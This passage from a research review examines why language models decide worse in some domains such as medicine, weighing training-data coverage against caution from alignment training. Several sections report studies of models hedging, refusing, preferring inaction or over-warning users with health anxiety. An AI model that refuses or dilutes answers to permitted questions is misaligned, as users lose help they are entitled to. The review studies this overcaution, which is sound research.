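The HABIB_TAZ team trained small models on syllogisms generated by a program from rules. This fits the idea that varied examples of a problem teach a model to ignore its subject matter. However, the training also penalized bias directly, and a system built for syllogisms is weak evidence about a general chatbot. The competition's other systems often used a program to do the logic. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), for example, rewrote each argument in abstract form and then applied fixed rules. For medicine, *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) cites a 2025 study in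 which models scored between 23% and 70% on biomedical syllogisms without being given examples, but those scores can't establish a gap without matched syllogisms about another subject.

### Accuracy and the frequency of a task

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested frequency more directly. It compared common tasks with rare ones of about equal difficulty and, for some of them, counted how often each appeared in C4, a public collection of web text. In one test, GPT-4 decoded messages in which every letter was shifted by a fixed number of places. It scored 82% for a shift of one and 76% for a shift of three, both common on the internet, but 2% for a shift of two. It also scored 33% on multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but 0% on multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

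Their sorting results come closest to a test of pairings:

| Task | Mentions in C4 | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Words, alphabetical order** | 95,942 | 80% |
| **Words, reverse alphabetical order** | 629 | 32% |
| **Numbers, ascending order** | 21,562 | 82% |
| **Numbers, descending order** | 31,378 | 80% |

GPT-4 could sort numbers in reverse order, and it could sort words. It did badly only at sorting words in reverse order, a combination that is rare in C4. A domain gap in medicine would follow the same pattern if a model could ignore sunk costs and could reason about medicine, but its training data rarely combined the two.

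In these tests the prompt stated the task, and for the ciphers it also gave the shift and an example. GPT-4 therefore failed mostly at carrying out the procedure, not at recognizing it. So training coverage may affect how well a model carries out a procedure as well as whether it recognizes one, and a gap that remains when the prompt names the method could still come from uneven coverage.

Newer training has weakened the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4 had scored 76% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 3% when using the second letters, while o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. But frequency still mattered on harder problems. When all the words to be sorted began with i, o1-preview did substantially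 better in alphabetical than in reverse order. It also used far more text to reason about the second-letter acronyms than about the first-letter ones. A tester who finds no gap between domains in a current model should therefore try harder questions and compare how much reasoning each domain takes.

The studies of GPT-4 and o1-preview are observational, since nobody outside OpenAI controlled the models' training data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports a controlled experiment using invented tasks that were unlikely to appear in ordinary text. These tasks were mixed at chosen frequencies into the training data of OLMo models of several sizes. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. If the same is true of pairings, coverage gaps should shrink as models grow, though they could remain for the rarest pairings.

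Zheng also gave GPT-4o mini further training on cheerful or gloomy text. After training on fictional financial news, the cheerful version chose the stock 59% of the time and the gloomy version 34%. After training on fictional restaurant reviews, the figures were 51% and 42%. The mood of the text thus affected investment choices more when the text was about finance, as the coverage explanation would suggest, but restaurant reviews also had an effect. Because Zheng varied the mood of the text and not the number of examples, the experiment provides only indirect evidence about the frequency of pairings.

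### Changed names and changed numbers

If models depend heavily on familiar surface details, changing the names in a math problem should lower their accuracy. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 grade-school problems into templates, made 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models on them. Changing names, such as those of people and foods, had a modest effect, while changing the numbers lowered accuracy more. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the scores on the new versions, possibly because some of the originals had been in the training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o.

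The researchers also stress that scores varied between versions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. But at 80% accuracy, chance alone would separate the best and worst of 50 sets of 100 independent questions by about 18 points. The lower average on new versions is better evidence that the models relied on familiar problems.

The result counts mildly against a strong version of the coverage explanation for domain gaps, since the models coped fairly well with new surface details. But a shopping problem about pears instead of apples is still a shopping problem, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not move their problems into hospitals or parliaments, where models would be more likely to interpret them differently. The models they tested are also old now, and grade-school arithmetic is too easy to reveal much about the strongest current models.

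### Economic context and expert roles

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests 19 models, including newer ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on findings from published economics and finance research. The models predict whether one thing raises or lowers another, has no significant effect or has mixed effects. On 273 questions, adding a description of the economic setting raised average accuracy from 67.96% to 73.61%. In a related test, lengthening the descriptions from 100 to 300 words added only 0.66 percentage points.

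Context in this benchmark can change the correct answer, so the first gain may not show that context helps models recognize the problem. A higher minimum wage may reduce employment in one labor market and not in another, so a model that knows the setting has more information. In a matched domain test, the setting does not affect the answer, and any benefit from it would need another explanation.

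The benchmark's other checks are more informative about coverage. Lee and colleagues examined whether models did better on findings from heavily cited papers, which probably appear more often in training text. They found no significant association, but their estimate is imprecise. It is consistent with the odds of a correct answer falling by a third or rising 2.6 times with 1,000 more citations. They also asked the models to name the paper behind a question. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the paper for 78% of a sample of 68 questions, but naming the paper was not reliably linked to answering correctly for any of the models. Exposure to a particular result therefore doesn't seem to explain much, though exposure to a *kind* of problem might.

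When the prompt included a related study with a misleading result, base versions of Qwen3 followed it more often than the instruction-tuned versions did, by 30.5 points on average. This weakness was therefore present before post-training, which reduced it. When the prompt included a related study with a correctly reported result, accuracy rose by about 4 points if its answer matched the target's and fell by almost 12 if it didn't, so models partly copy the answers in examples. A test of the fourth prediction should therefore use examples whose answers are evenly split, because copying may otherwise be mistaken for learning.

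Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, changed the role instead of the context. OpenAI's o1-mini divided a budget between two goods, as in the revealed-preference tests described earlier, with a basic prompt or in the role of a biotechnology expert or an economist. The results look dramatic at first:

| Role | Average CCEI (1 is perfect) | GARP violations |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic** | 0.916 | 99 |
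| **Biotechnology expert** | 0.127 | 88 |
| **Economist** | 0.298 | 100 |

Andrews interprets this as a large drop in GARP compliance, but the biotechnology expert had fewer violations than the basic version. A CCEI of 0.127 would mean that the model wasted up to 87% of its budget, which is hard to reconcile with such similar violation counts. Wen also reports a CCEI of 0.873 for the GPT results of Chen and colleagues, which were nearly perfect with the original wording. An error in the calculations seems quite possible.

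Even if the figures are right, they fit the coverage explanation poorly. Economists and budget exercises are a very familiar pairing, so under that explanation the economist role should have helped.

### How well the explanation fits

Uneven coverage fits the technology gap on the welfare theorems well, because the subject is harmless and the models did better with standard textbook goods. It could also explain why GPT-4 Turbo's errors about treatments did not lean toward or away from risk, since a model that does not reliably choose the right calculation could err in either direction. The mistake over Jobs P and Q fits less well, because GPT-4 Turbo had made the right calculation in that case.

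The pattern across models is ambiguous too. If stronger models learn rarer pairings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have had a smaller technology gap than the weaker Claude 3 Haiku, but its gap was larger. This may be because Haiku also did worse with consumer goods, which would leave less room for a gap.

A more basic difficulty is that the explanation is too easy to apply after the fact. If a model does badly in medicine, someone can suppose that medical sunk cost exercises are rare in its training data, and if it does well, that they are common enough. Testing the claim requires counting the exercises in each domain before looking at the scores, but developers don't publish the training data of models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

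Public text is an imperfect substitute for a model's training text. In the public corpus C4, a letter shift of 13 is by far the most common cipher, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from C4. Even with full access to the training text, it is hard to count how often a problem appears because the same problem can take many forms. A search for "sunk cost" would miss a story about a patient who stays on a useless drug because it was expensive.

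Researchers could avoid the counting by adapting the method of *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They would train several copies of an open model, adding the same number of sunk cost exercises to each copy's training data but varying how many are medical. They would then test every copy on matched questions about medicine, business and sport. If the medical gap shrank as the medical share grew, with no alignment training involved, the result would show that uneven coverage can cause such gaps, though it would not necessarily explain the ones in STEER.

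## Caution from alignment training as an explanation

The other main explanation for a medical gap, after uneven coverage in pretraining, is the training that comes afterwards. In STEER, Raman and colleagues conjectured that GPT-4 Turbo's choices between treatments became noisier because medicine was treated as a sensitive subject during RLHF. This is plausible because developers have good reason to make a chatbot careful with medical advice, and habits learned from conversations about real symptoms could carry over to questions that only require comparing two sums.

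Raman and colleagues did not test the conjecture, though their 14 models included Falcon and Llama-2 both with and without instruction or chat tuning. If that tuning caused the medical gap, the gap should be larger in the tuned versions. Falcon would have been a poor test because the larger model scored 34.55% without tuning and 35.73% with it, not far above guessing, and a model that mostly guesses does about equally badly in every domain. Llama-2 70B was more accurate, but the paper's table of average scores omits its chat version. Outsiders can't test the conjecture on GPT-4 Turbo, the model that prompted it, because OpenAI has never released a version without alignment training.

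### Four ways caution could lower accuracy

"Caution" covers several habits, and they leave different errors behind.

| Form of caution | Example | Where the errors fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusing or hedging** | Says that both treatments have merits and that a doctor should decide | On all kinds of question, with no option chosen |
| **Preferring the safer option** | Picks the treatment with the milder worst outcome | On questions where the riskier option is correct |
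| **Preferring inaction** | Advises against booking an operation, and also against canceling one | On questions where acting is correct |
| **Disturbing the answer without a direction** | Starts to discuss the patient and loses track of the sums | Evenly on all kinds of question |

Refusals are easy to spot when a model can write freely. If the tester forces it to pick an option, it may pick almost at random, and the hedging then looks like noise. Hedging is also weak evidence of safety training, since models in STEER-ME equivocated about technology markets, which developers have little reason to treat as sensitive.

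A preference for inaction often coincides with a preference for safety, as when a model advises against surgery. But the two can conflict when inaction is unsafe, for example if a model recommends leaving a patient on a drug that has stopped working.

A preference for safer treatments doesn't fit GPT-4 Turbo's errors well, because they leaned neither toward risk nor away from it. The version of the explanation that fits best is that alignment training disrupts the model's choices without making them consistently safer or riskier. Training on medical conversations might teach a model to ask about symptoms and recommend a specialist. Given a bare gamble about treatments, the model might begin that kind of response and then choose on some basis other than the arithmetic. But uneven coverage predicts the same scatter of errors, so GPT-4 Turbo's results don't favor either explanation.

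The sunk cost result fits even worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to continue failing medical projects, which is hardly the safe choice. Someone could call it cautious because abandoning a project might deprive patients of a treatment, or because continuing leaves things as they are. But if the model had abandoned too many medical projects, caution would have explained that just as easily. To test the explanation, researchers have to decide in advance which answer counts as cautious.

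### Telling a bias from noise

Suppose a medical test has 100 questions where the safer treatment is correct and 100 where the riskier one is. Two imaginary models take it:

| | Cautious model | Noisy model |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy when the safer treatment is correct** | 95% | 70% |
| **Accuracy when the riskier treatment is correct** | 45% | 70% |
| **Average accuracy** | 70% | 70% |
| **Sensitivity (d′)** | 1.52 | 1.05 |
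| **Criterion (c)** | 0.89 | 0 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate skill from a leaning toward one response. Let H be the share of questions on which the model picks the riskier treatment when that treatment is correct, and F the share on which it picks the riskier treatment when that is wrong. The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is 1.645. Then:

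- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Sensitivity measures how well the model distinguishes good risks from bad ones. The criterion measures how much the model leans against the riskier option, with 0 meaning no leaning either way.

For the cautious model, H is 0.45 and F is 0.05. Their z-values are −0.126 and −1.645, which gives d′ = 1.52 and c = 0.89. For the noisy model, H is 0.70 and F is 0.30, with z-values of 0.524 and −0.524, so d′ = 1.05 and c = 0. The cautious model is therefore better at the underlying skill, even though the two models have the same average accuracy. With the same d′ but no bias (c = 0), it would score 78%.

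That 78% depends on the assumptions of signal detection theory. The cautious model might instead ignore the numbers on half of the questions, pick the safer treatment on those, and get 90% of the other half right. This would also produce 95% and 45%, but removing the habit would raise accuracy to 90% rather than 78%. The tester can find out which description fits better by varying the margin between the treatments. Under signal detection theory, the model rarely rejects the riskier treatment when it is much better than the safer one, whereas a model that ignores the numbers on half of the questions still rejects it about half the time.

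Equal scores on the two kinds of question don't prove that the errors are random, though. A model that refuses a quarter of all questions and gets 93% of the others right will also score about 70% on each kind. So can a model that prefers inaction, if doing nothing is the safer option in half of the questions of each kind and the riskier one in the rest. If it gets 95% right where doing nothing is correct and 45% where acting is correct, it averages 70% whether the safer or the riskier option is correct, and the criterion is 0. A tester therefore has to count refusals separately and record which option is the inactive one. GPT-4 Turbo's apparent noise could in principle include either pattern, although a choice between two treatments usually doesn't offer the option of doing nothing.

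A weak preference for safety is also easy to miss. A model that scores 77% on questions where the safer treatment is correct and 63% on questions where the riskier one is correct has a criterion of 0.2. With 100 independent questions of each kind, that is only about two standard errors from zero. The observation about GPT-4 Turbo is therefore better evidence against a strong preference for safety than against a weak one.

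### Risk-taking before and after training

If alignment training makes models cautious, a model should take fewer risks after the training than before. Several studies have made that comparison, mostly using decisions about money.

In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) found the largest change. They trained a Mistral model that had little earlier alignment training on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. They had about 60 examples of each quality and held back a quarter for testing. They then gave each version of the model $10 and asked how much it would stake on an even chance of doubling or losing the stake. The average stake fell from $6.98 before the training to $1.82 after training on all three qualities together. After training on harmlessness alone, the model staked exactly $5 every time.

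Every stake in this game has an expected gain of zero. A $5 stake, for example, is as likely to gain $5 as to lose it. Any stake would therefore be correct under a risk-neutral answer key, so the result shows a change of preference rather than a loss of accuracy.

In a more realistic task, the model divided money between a stock fund and a Treasury note after seeing their past returns. Alignment training reduced the share in stocks from 43% to 4% when the returns came from recessions, and from 54% to 35% when they came from other periods. Even when told to love risk, the fully trained version invested less than the original.

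In one further test, which does bear on accuracy, the versions read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and predicted changes in capital spending, on a scale from −1 for a substantial cut to 1 for a substantial increase. Training on any single quality made the predictions more informative about later spending. Training on all three lowered the average prediction from 0.124 to 0.001, and the predictions no longer had a statistically significant relationship with later spending. The model may have been hedging, since answering "no change" or "no information" almost every time would produce an average near zero. The fully trained version did no worse on a general test of ability, with 36% correct compared with 28% before. This is the best evidence that training for good behavior can spoil a model's judgments without making it less capable. But it comes from one small model making financial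 predictions, and the training was a crude imitation of what developers do.

Developers' own training seems to have a milder effect. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of two open models on a standard 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. They also had the models choose between random pairs of gambles and looked for the utility function that best predicted the choices. Accuracy here is how often the function predicted a model's choice, not how often the choice was correct.

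| | Risk tolerance, base | Risk tolerance, tuned | Choices predicted, base | Choices predicted, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 27.8 | 25.6 | 70% | 94% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 26.9 | 22.7 | 75% | 83% |

Both models became slightly more cautious after tuning, but all four scores fall in the test's "average" range. Their choices also became more regular, which matters more for the conjecture because they should have become harder to predict if tuning generally disturbed decisions. Tuning could still disturb medical decisions, since these gambles were about money.

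The tuned versions also responded more strongly to instructions about risk. Switching between a cautious prompt and an aggressive one moved the base Llama model's risk score by 10 points and the tuned version's by 27. This is hard to reconcile with the persistent caution that Ouyang and colleagues found. The difference may come from their narrow set of examples, which taught little except how to be harmless, helpful and honest.

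Wang and colleagues also report in their abstract that models aligned with RLHF deviated more from every utility function. This is weak support for the conjecture, because the only other models in their table are a mathematics model and a reasoning model, and neither is a good test of safety training.

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three pairs of Qwen models on several versions of the St. Petersburg game. In this game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every tails. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected prize, making it infinite, yet people will pay only a small amount to play. The instruction-tuned model bid less than its partner in 25 of 48 comparisons, the same in 18 and more in 5.

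Some of these lower bids would count as errors under a risk-neutral answer key. When the game stops after 20 tosses, for example, its expected prize is $21. Responses that followed such mathematical limits fell from 17 of 42 among the base models to 8 of 42 among the tuned ones. So tuning can move a model away from the benchmark answer and toward a more human one. Huang and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether safety policies, other instruction tuning or the training data caused these patterns. One of the three "base" models also lacks the "Base" label the other two have, so it may already have had some post-training.

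Together, these studies make it likely that post-training often reduces financial risk-taking. To explain a medical gap, the training would have to affect medical decisions more than decisions about money or sport, because a model that became equally cautious about everything would have no gap between subjects on matched questions.

### Concern about health and choices about health

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check!*, come closer to comparing subjects. They gave models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V2.5 the DOSPERT questionnaire, which asks about willingness to take risks and how risky each activity seems. The models rated risks to health and morality much higher than people did, but their answers about what they would do often showed less concern than people's.

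This is a problem for a simple version of the caution explanation. Strong warnings about health risks don't guarantee safer choices, and Sun and colleagues likewise found that the response to a risk doesn't always match the perceived level of risk. The models' answers also expressed great concern about recreational risks such as extreme sports, so this concern wasn't limited to subjects that developers treat as sensitive.

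This evidence is limited because a chatbot has no body to injure, and its answers to a personal questionnaire may have little to do with the advice it gives. The questionnaire also has no correct answers. Most of the models are now old, and Zhou and colleagues did not compare them before and after safety training.

### A preference for doing nothing

The evidence that post-training causes caution is more direct when the caution takes the form of inaction. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to people and to language models (GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 in an earlier version of the paper). Both showed omission bias, judging harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting, but the bias was stronger in the models. Unlike people, most of the models also favored the answer "no", so rewording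 a question could reverse their advice. The researchers found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. They then compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the biases probably came from the fine-tuning.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured omission bias in 13 models with a larger set of 218 dilemmas. Each dilemma has two versions with the same possible outcomes but opposite defaults. For example, in one version a friend will kill an injured deer to end its suffering if you say so, and the question is whether you will tell the friend to do it. In the other, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether you will stop them. Someone who thinks the deer should be killed will answer yes to the first question and no to the second. A model that answers no to both accepts the default each time, even though the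 two defaults lead to opposite outcomes.

The same test would also work in medicine. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that would let a scheduled operation go ahead but would not schedule the same operation if it weren't already planned. The patient's condition and the risks are identical in both cases, so the two recommendations can't both be based on the medical facts.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times |
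|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 55% | 1% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 45% | 2% |
| **GLM-4.6** | 25% | 2% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 18% | 0.5% |
| **Grok 4.3** | 12% | 15% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 6% | 23% |
| **GPT-4o** | 6% | 9% |

The models don't all share the same tendency, since Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 4.3 were more likely to intervene both times than to do nothing both times. The rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers selected cases on which moral theories disagree. The eight models in the main test averaged 30% on the selected dilemmas and about 17% on a random sample of the original set.

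Lee and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model in each of three families, and the larger model always showed less omission bias. For Llama 3.1, the bias fell from 49% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 70 billion. If the two sizes had similar alignment training, that training can't be the whole cause, although it may affect a weaker model more. Lee and colleagues did not examine different stages of training.

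The measure is also flawed because inaction is always the "no" answer in OMIT. A model that tends to answer "no" whatever the question would therefore appear to have omission bias. Given what Cheung and colleagues found, this tendency could account for part of the result. Adding questions where "yes" means inaction, such as "Will you let your friend continue?", would distinguish it from omission bias.

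The order of reasoning made a large difference. Asking the models to think before answering cut the average from 30% to 14%, though it also raised the rate of acting both times from 6% to 14%. When the models first gave a tentative answer and then imagined the opposite default, the average rose to 57%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models defend an early "no". If so, inaction is partly a quick first response, and tests that require an immediate answer will show more of it than users of reasoning models see.

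This research suggests a simple check for the sunk cost questions. The tester asks the model whether to stop a medical project that will otherwise continue, then whether to fund one that will otherwise end, with the same costs and revenue in both cases. A model that prefers inaction will let the first project continue and the second end, while one that commits the sunk cost fallacy will keep both going.

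### When a cautious answer is the right one

Caution in a medical answer is a fault only if a bolder answer would have been better. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment*, argue that a bolder answer would often be better for people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. A model that tells them to watch for symptoms of a very unlikely illness, or to see a doctor just to be safe, may worsen their anxiety. It may also lead them to have needless tests, or make them so afraid of contamination that they avoid clinics when they need care.

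The evidence is thin. The researchers put 21 questions to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-235B. One of them labeled the responses, and a second person labeled ten of those. The two agreed moderately overall, but hardly better than chance on whether a response was balanced, the judgment that matters most here. The questions came from two members of the team with experience of obsessive-compulsive disorder, and the researchers did not look for answers that were too relaxed.

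They also concede that "better safe than sorry" can suit ordinary users with real health concerns. Expected utility explains why both positions can be right. Suppose a symptom has a 1% chance of being serious, missing a serious illness reduces utility by 500 units, and a doctor's visit reduces it by 1. Staying at home has an expected loss of 5, so the visit is better. For a user whose compulsive checking gets worse with every such recommendation, the visit might reduce utility by 10, and then reassurance is better. If the chance of serious illness were 0.1%, staying at home would have an expected loss of only 0.5, and the visit would be a mistake for both users.

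A chatbot often lacks information about the probabilities, the patient's history or the effect of its advice. The best response may then be to request the missing facts or recommend an examination that would supply them. A benchmark question that states every probability and utility removes this reason for caution, as long as its answer key doesn't rest on a disputed attitude to risk. The same caution can therefore be useful in conversation but cause errors on the benchmark, and it would be a mistake for developers to train it away just to improve a score.

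Outright refusals were rare in some recent tests. In Huang and colleagues' coin game, about 3.3% of responses were refusals. Two people both labeled ten of Guo and colleagues' responses, and neither marked any as a refusal. Among the 30 older models that Ouyang and colleagues tested, refusals to describe an attitude to risk were common enough to need their own category. Models that refused more often also staked less, by about $1.21 for every additional 100 refusals out of 180 attempts.

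But these tests used very different questions, so the figures don't establish that medical refusals have declined. To measure a trend, a tester would have to put the same medical questions to successive versions of a model and count refusals and disclaimers separately, because a disclaimer doesn't lower accuracy if the model still names the right treatment. The tester should also count hedged answers separately, since Zhang and colleagues found that rewording the odds mostly changed advice to or from "uncertain".

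### An experiment to separate the causes

Medicine is a poor subject for separating coverage from caution, because it may be both rarely paired with a given kind of problem and sensitive. The tester needs subjects that differ in one respect at a time. For maximizing expected utility, they could be:

| | Harmless subject | Sensitive subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Common pairing** | Dice games | Medical treatments |
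| **Rare pairing** | Pottery glazes | Antidotes to a rare poison |

These placements are guesses. To check them, the tester would need to count both the problems about each subject in the pretraining text and the refusals and warnings about it in the safety training data. This requires an open model such as OLMo, whose developers publish its training data.

The tester would then give matched questions on all four subjects to three versions of the model:

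1. the base version
2. an instruction-tuned version, trained on helpful answers with no special treatment of sensitive subjects
3. a safety-tuned version, with the same instruction tuning followed by safety training

Because any extra training could change the answers, a fourth version should get the same amount on harmless examples. Base models often don't follow instructions well, so every version's prompt should include the same few solved problems.

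The next table gives invented accuracies for the base, instruction-tuned and safety-tuned versions, in that order. For simplicity, we assume instruction tuning helps equally with every subject.

| | If coverage is the cause | If caution from safety training is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Dice games** | 80%, 88%, 88% | 80%, 88%, 88% |
| **Medical treatments** | 80%, 88%, 88% | 80%, 88%, 70% |
| **Pottery glazes** | 60%, 68%, 68% | 80%, 88%, 88% |
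| **Antidotes** | 60%, 68%, 68% | 80%, 88%, 70% |

If coverage is the cause, the base model is already worse at glazes and antidotes, and safety training does not change that. If caution is the cause, the base model does equally well on all four subjects, and accuracy on treatments and antidotes falls only after safety training. If accuracy instead falls during instruction tuning, that would suggest chat training in general is the cause, which would fit Cheung and colleagues' result.

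Both causes could also operate at once. Antidotes would then score lowest, starting low and falling further by the end. If accuracy fell for antidotes but not for treatments, safety training would seem to weaken only skills that were already weak.

The main measure is how much more accuracy falls in sensitive subjects than in harmless ones when safety training is added. It is 18 points in the caution column. Detecting a true difference of 10 points would take roughly 590 independent questions for each combination of subject type and model version, under the same assumptions as the earlier sample-size estimates but without pairing. Giving every version the same questions should reduce that number. If accuracy does fall, the criterion, the refusal count and the reversed defaults would show which form of caution was responsible.

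Researchers have carried out parts of this experiment. Wang et al. and Huang et al. compared base and tuned models but did not isolate safety training. Ouyang et al. came closer, but only in finance. Cheung et al. compared models with and without fine-tuning on moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answers.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) is the closest in design. It is a causal experiment on whether models' cognitive biases come from pretraining, fine-tuning or random variation between training runs. It concludes that the biases originate mainly in pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies them, which gives pretraining a larger role than Cheung and colleagues gave it for omission bias. Different biases may well have different origins. A bias from pretraining also need not produce a gap between domains, since it could be equally strong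 in all of them.

None of these studies tests both common and rare pairings in both sensitive and harmless subjects, so none can show whether coverage or caution causes a medical gap. Anyone who runs the full experiment should also train each version several times from different random starting points, because with only one run of each, a chance difference could look like an effect of safety training.

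## Narrowing the gap and choosing a model

A user who finds that a model is weak in one domain can change the prompt, switch on reasoning or choose another model. Researchers have tested many such remedies, but have usually measured their effect on average accuracy or consistency. Neither measure shows whether a remedy helps in the model's weakest domain, because the average can rise while accuracy in that domain does not change.

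### Explanations and examples

In the STEER experiments, Raman and colleagues asked each model to explain its reasoning, either in the same reply as its answer or in a separate call beforehand. Every model's overall accuracy improved, with the largest gains on easy questions and on avoiding biases in decisions that involve chance. GPT-4 Turbo's normalized accuracy rose from 0.079 to 0.508 on avoiding the certainty effect (overvaluing sure outcomes) and from 0.390 to 0.865 on avoiding the reflection effect.

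The reflection effect is a reversal in people's attitude to risk when gains become losses. Many people who prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 would rather face an 80% chance of losing $4,000 than lose $3,000 for certain. STEER's questions on this effect test whether a model's attitude to risk stays consistent when the payoffs are losses.

If these questions have two options, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from about 54% to 75% on the certainty effect and from 70% to 93% on the reflection effect. These are large gains, but the model is old and the figures are averages over domains. Leyton-Brown's chart for the certainty effect covers gambling, jobs and medicine. An average of 75% could come from 75% in all three domains, or from 86% in gambling and jobs and 54% in medicine. In the second case, accuracy in the worst domain would still be close to chance, and the domain gap would be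 21 points.

Solved examples in the prompt also helped. They came from the same domain and grade as the question, so in medicine they showed the model a pairing of problem and subject that its training may lack. All models improved with up to three examples, and accuracy fell with four or more. This turning point is approximate because the researchers planned to use 0, 1, 2, 4 or 5 examples and used fewer when the prompt grew too long. Some models had scored below random guessing without examples, so part of the gain may come from learning how to state an answer. The paper reports no effect on the worst domain for either examples or explanations.

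### Models that reason before answering

Many current models reason at length without being asked. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 reasoning and conversational models on choices between two gambles. It measured how closely each model's choices matched those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. The correlation was at least 0.86 for the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and below 0.5 for conversational ones such as GPT-4.1. The reasoning models also changed their answers very little when the researchers swapped the options or reworded gains as losses.

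Some trials replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. A gamble with a 70% chance of $100 might appear as 15 payments of $100 and 5 of nothing. All the leading models then followed the expected payoff less closely. The change was moderate for the reasoning models and very large for the conversational ones. It was also large for most of the smaller open reasoning models, so reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem. Sampling error may explain part of the change, since 15 out of 20 is 75%, not 70%, and many models did better with 100 outcomes than with 20.

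This could produce a domain gap, because a question about a casino usually states the odds, while a doctor may have only a record of earlier patients. If a model does worse in medicine for that reason, counting the outcomes in the record and putting the percentages in the prompt might help. Ge and colleagues used only three pairs of money gambles, so their results can't show whether this would help in medicine.

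Their study also qualifies STEER's result on explanations. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the expected payoff, but a mathematical explanation often helped less. Both kinds made Claude Haiku 4.5 worse. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed, presumably because they had already reasoned before explaining.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models' choices satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, on which STEER bases its answer key. Besides transitivity, which rules out circular preferences, there are three:

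- *Completeness:* the model can compare any two options, and its choice doesn't depend on their order.
- *Continuity:* if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence:* mixing the same third gamble into both options doesn't change which one is better.

Models of several families and sizes satisfied the axioms more often with thinking mode on than off. This comparison doesn't show whether longer thinking is better than shorter thinking. The questions covered subjects such as economics and ethics, but the main scores combine them, so this result is also about average performance.

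Thinking did not stop a model from choosing badly when its prompt told it to act afraid. In one example, Qwen3-4B had to choose between saving one life for certain and a gamble that would save either three lives or five. It calculated that the gamble would save 3.5 lives on average but chose to save one, even though the gamble would save at least three. Deployers should therefore test any role or tone that their prompt adds.

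Work by Mikaelson and colleagues suggests why reasoning might narrow domain gaps. Older OpenAI models made more risk-neutral choices when they were prompted to reason first or shown all the choices together. Both changes make expected values easier to calculate and compare. A model that turns every decision into the same calculation will treat medicine and gambling alike, but it may also overlook things that should affect the decision. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the most consistent models, was surprisingly insensitive to legal and ethical constraints in the scenarios.

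Telling a model what to maximize can also change its choices. In some scenarios, such as one about farm policy, this instruction accounted for most of the variation between versions of the prompt. In others, which stated a consequence of a bad result, such as the closure of a bridge, the models' caution barely changed with the wording of the prompt. Stating the goal may therefore help when a question leaves it open, but not when the model treats some outcome as unacceptable.

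### Stating the odds both ways

Zhang and colleagues built FrameBench-HPS to test the wording of odds. The benchmark has 240 scenarios, 60 in each of four domains: healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. Each scenario appears with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of a good outcome, and each chance is worded neutrally, as a gain and as a loss, which makes 2,880 prompts.

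The seven models' advice changed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of cases, usually becoming more negative under the loss wording. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" to "no" and 681 from "yes" to "uncertain". Qwen3-VL-235B changed its advice least often, in 21.6% of cases, and GPT-4o mini most often, in 63.3%. GPT-5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o mini, still changed 33.4% of its recommendations. Models also rated the same action as riskier under the loss wording, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20% but by only 0.11 points when it was 80%. Three people who rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced each answer also found that the answers to the loss wording presented the action as riskier.

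Zhang and colleagues give no results by domain, so the benchmark doesn't show whether advice about health is less stable than advice about money.

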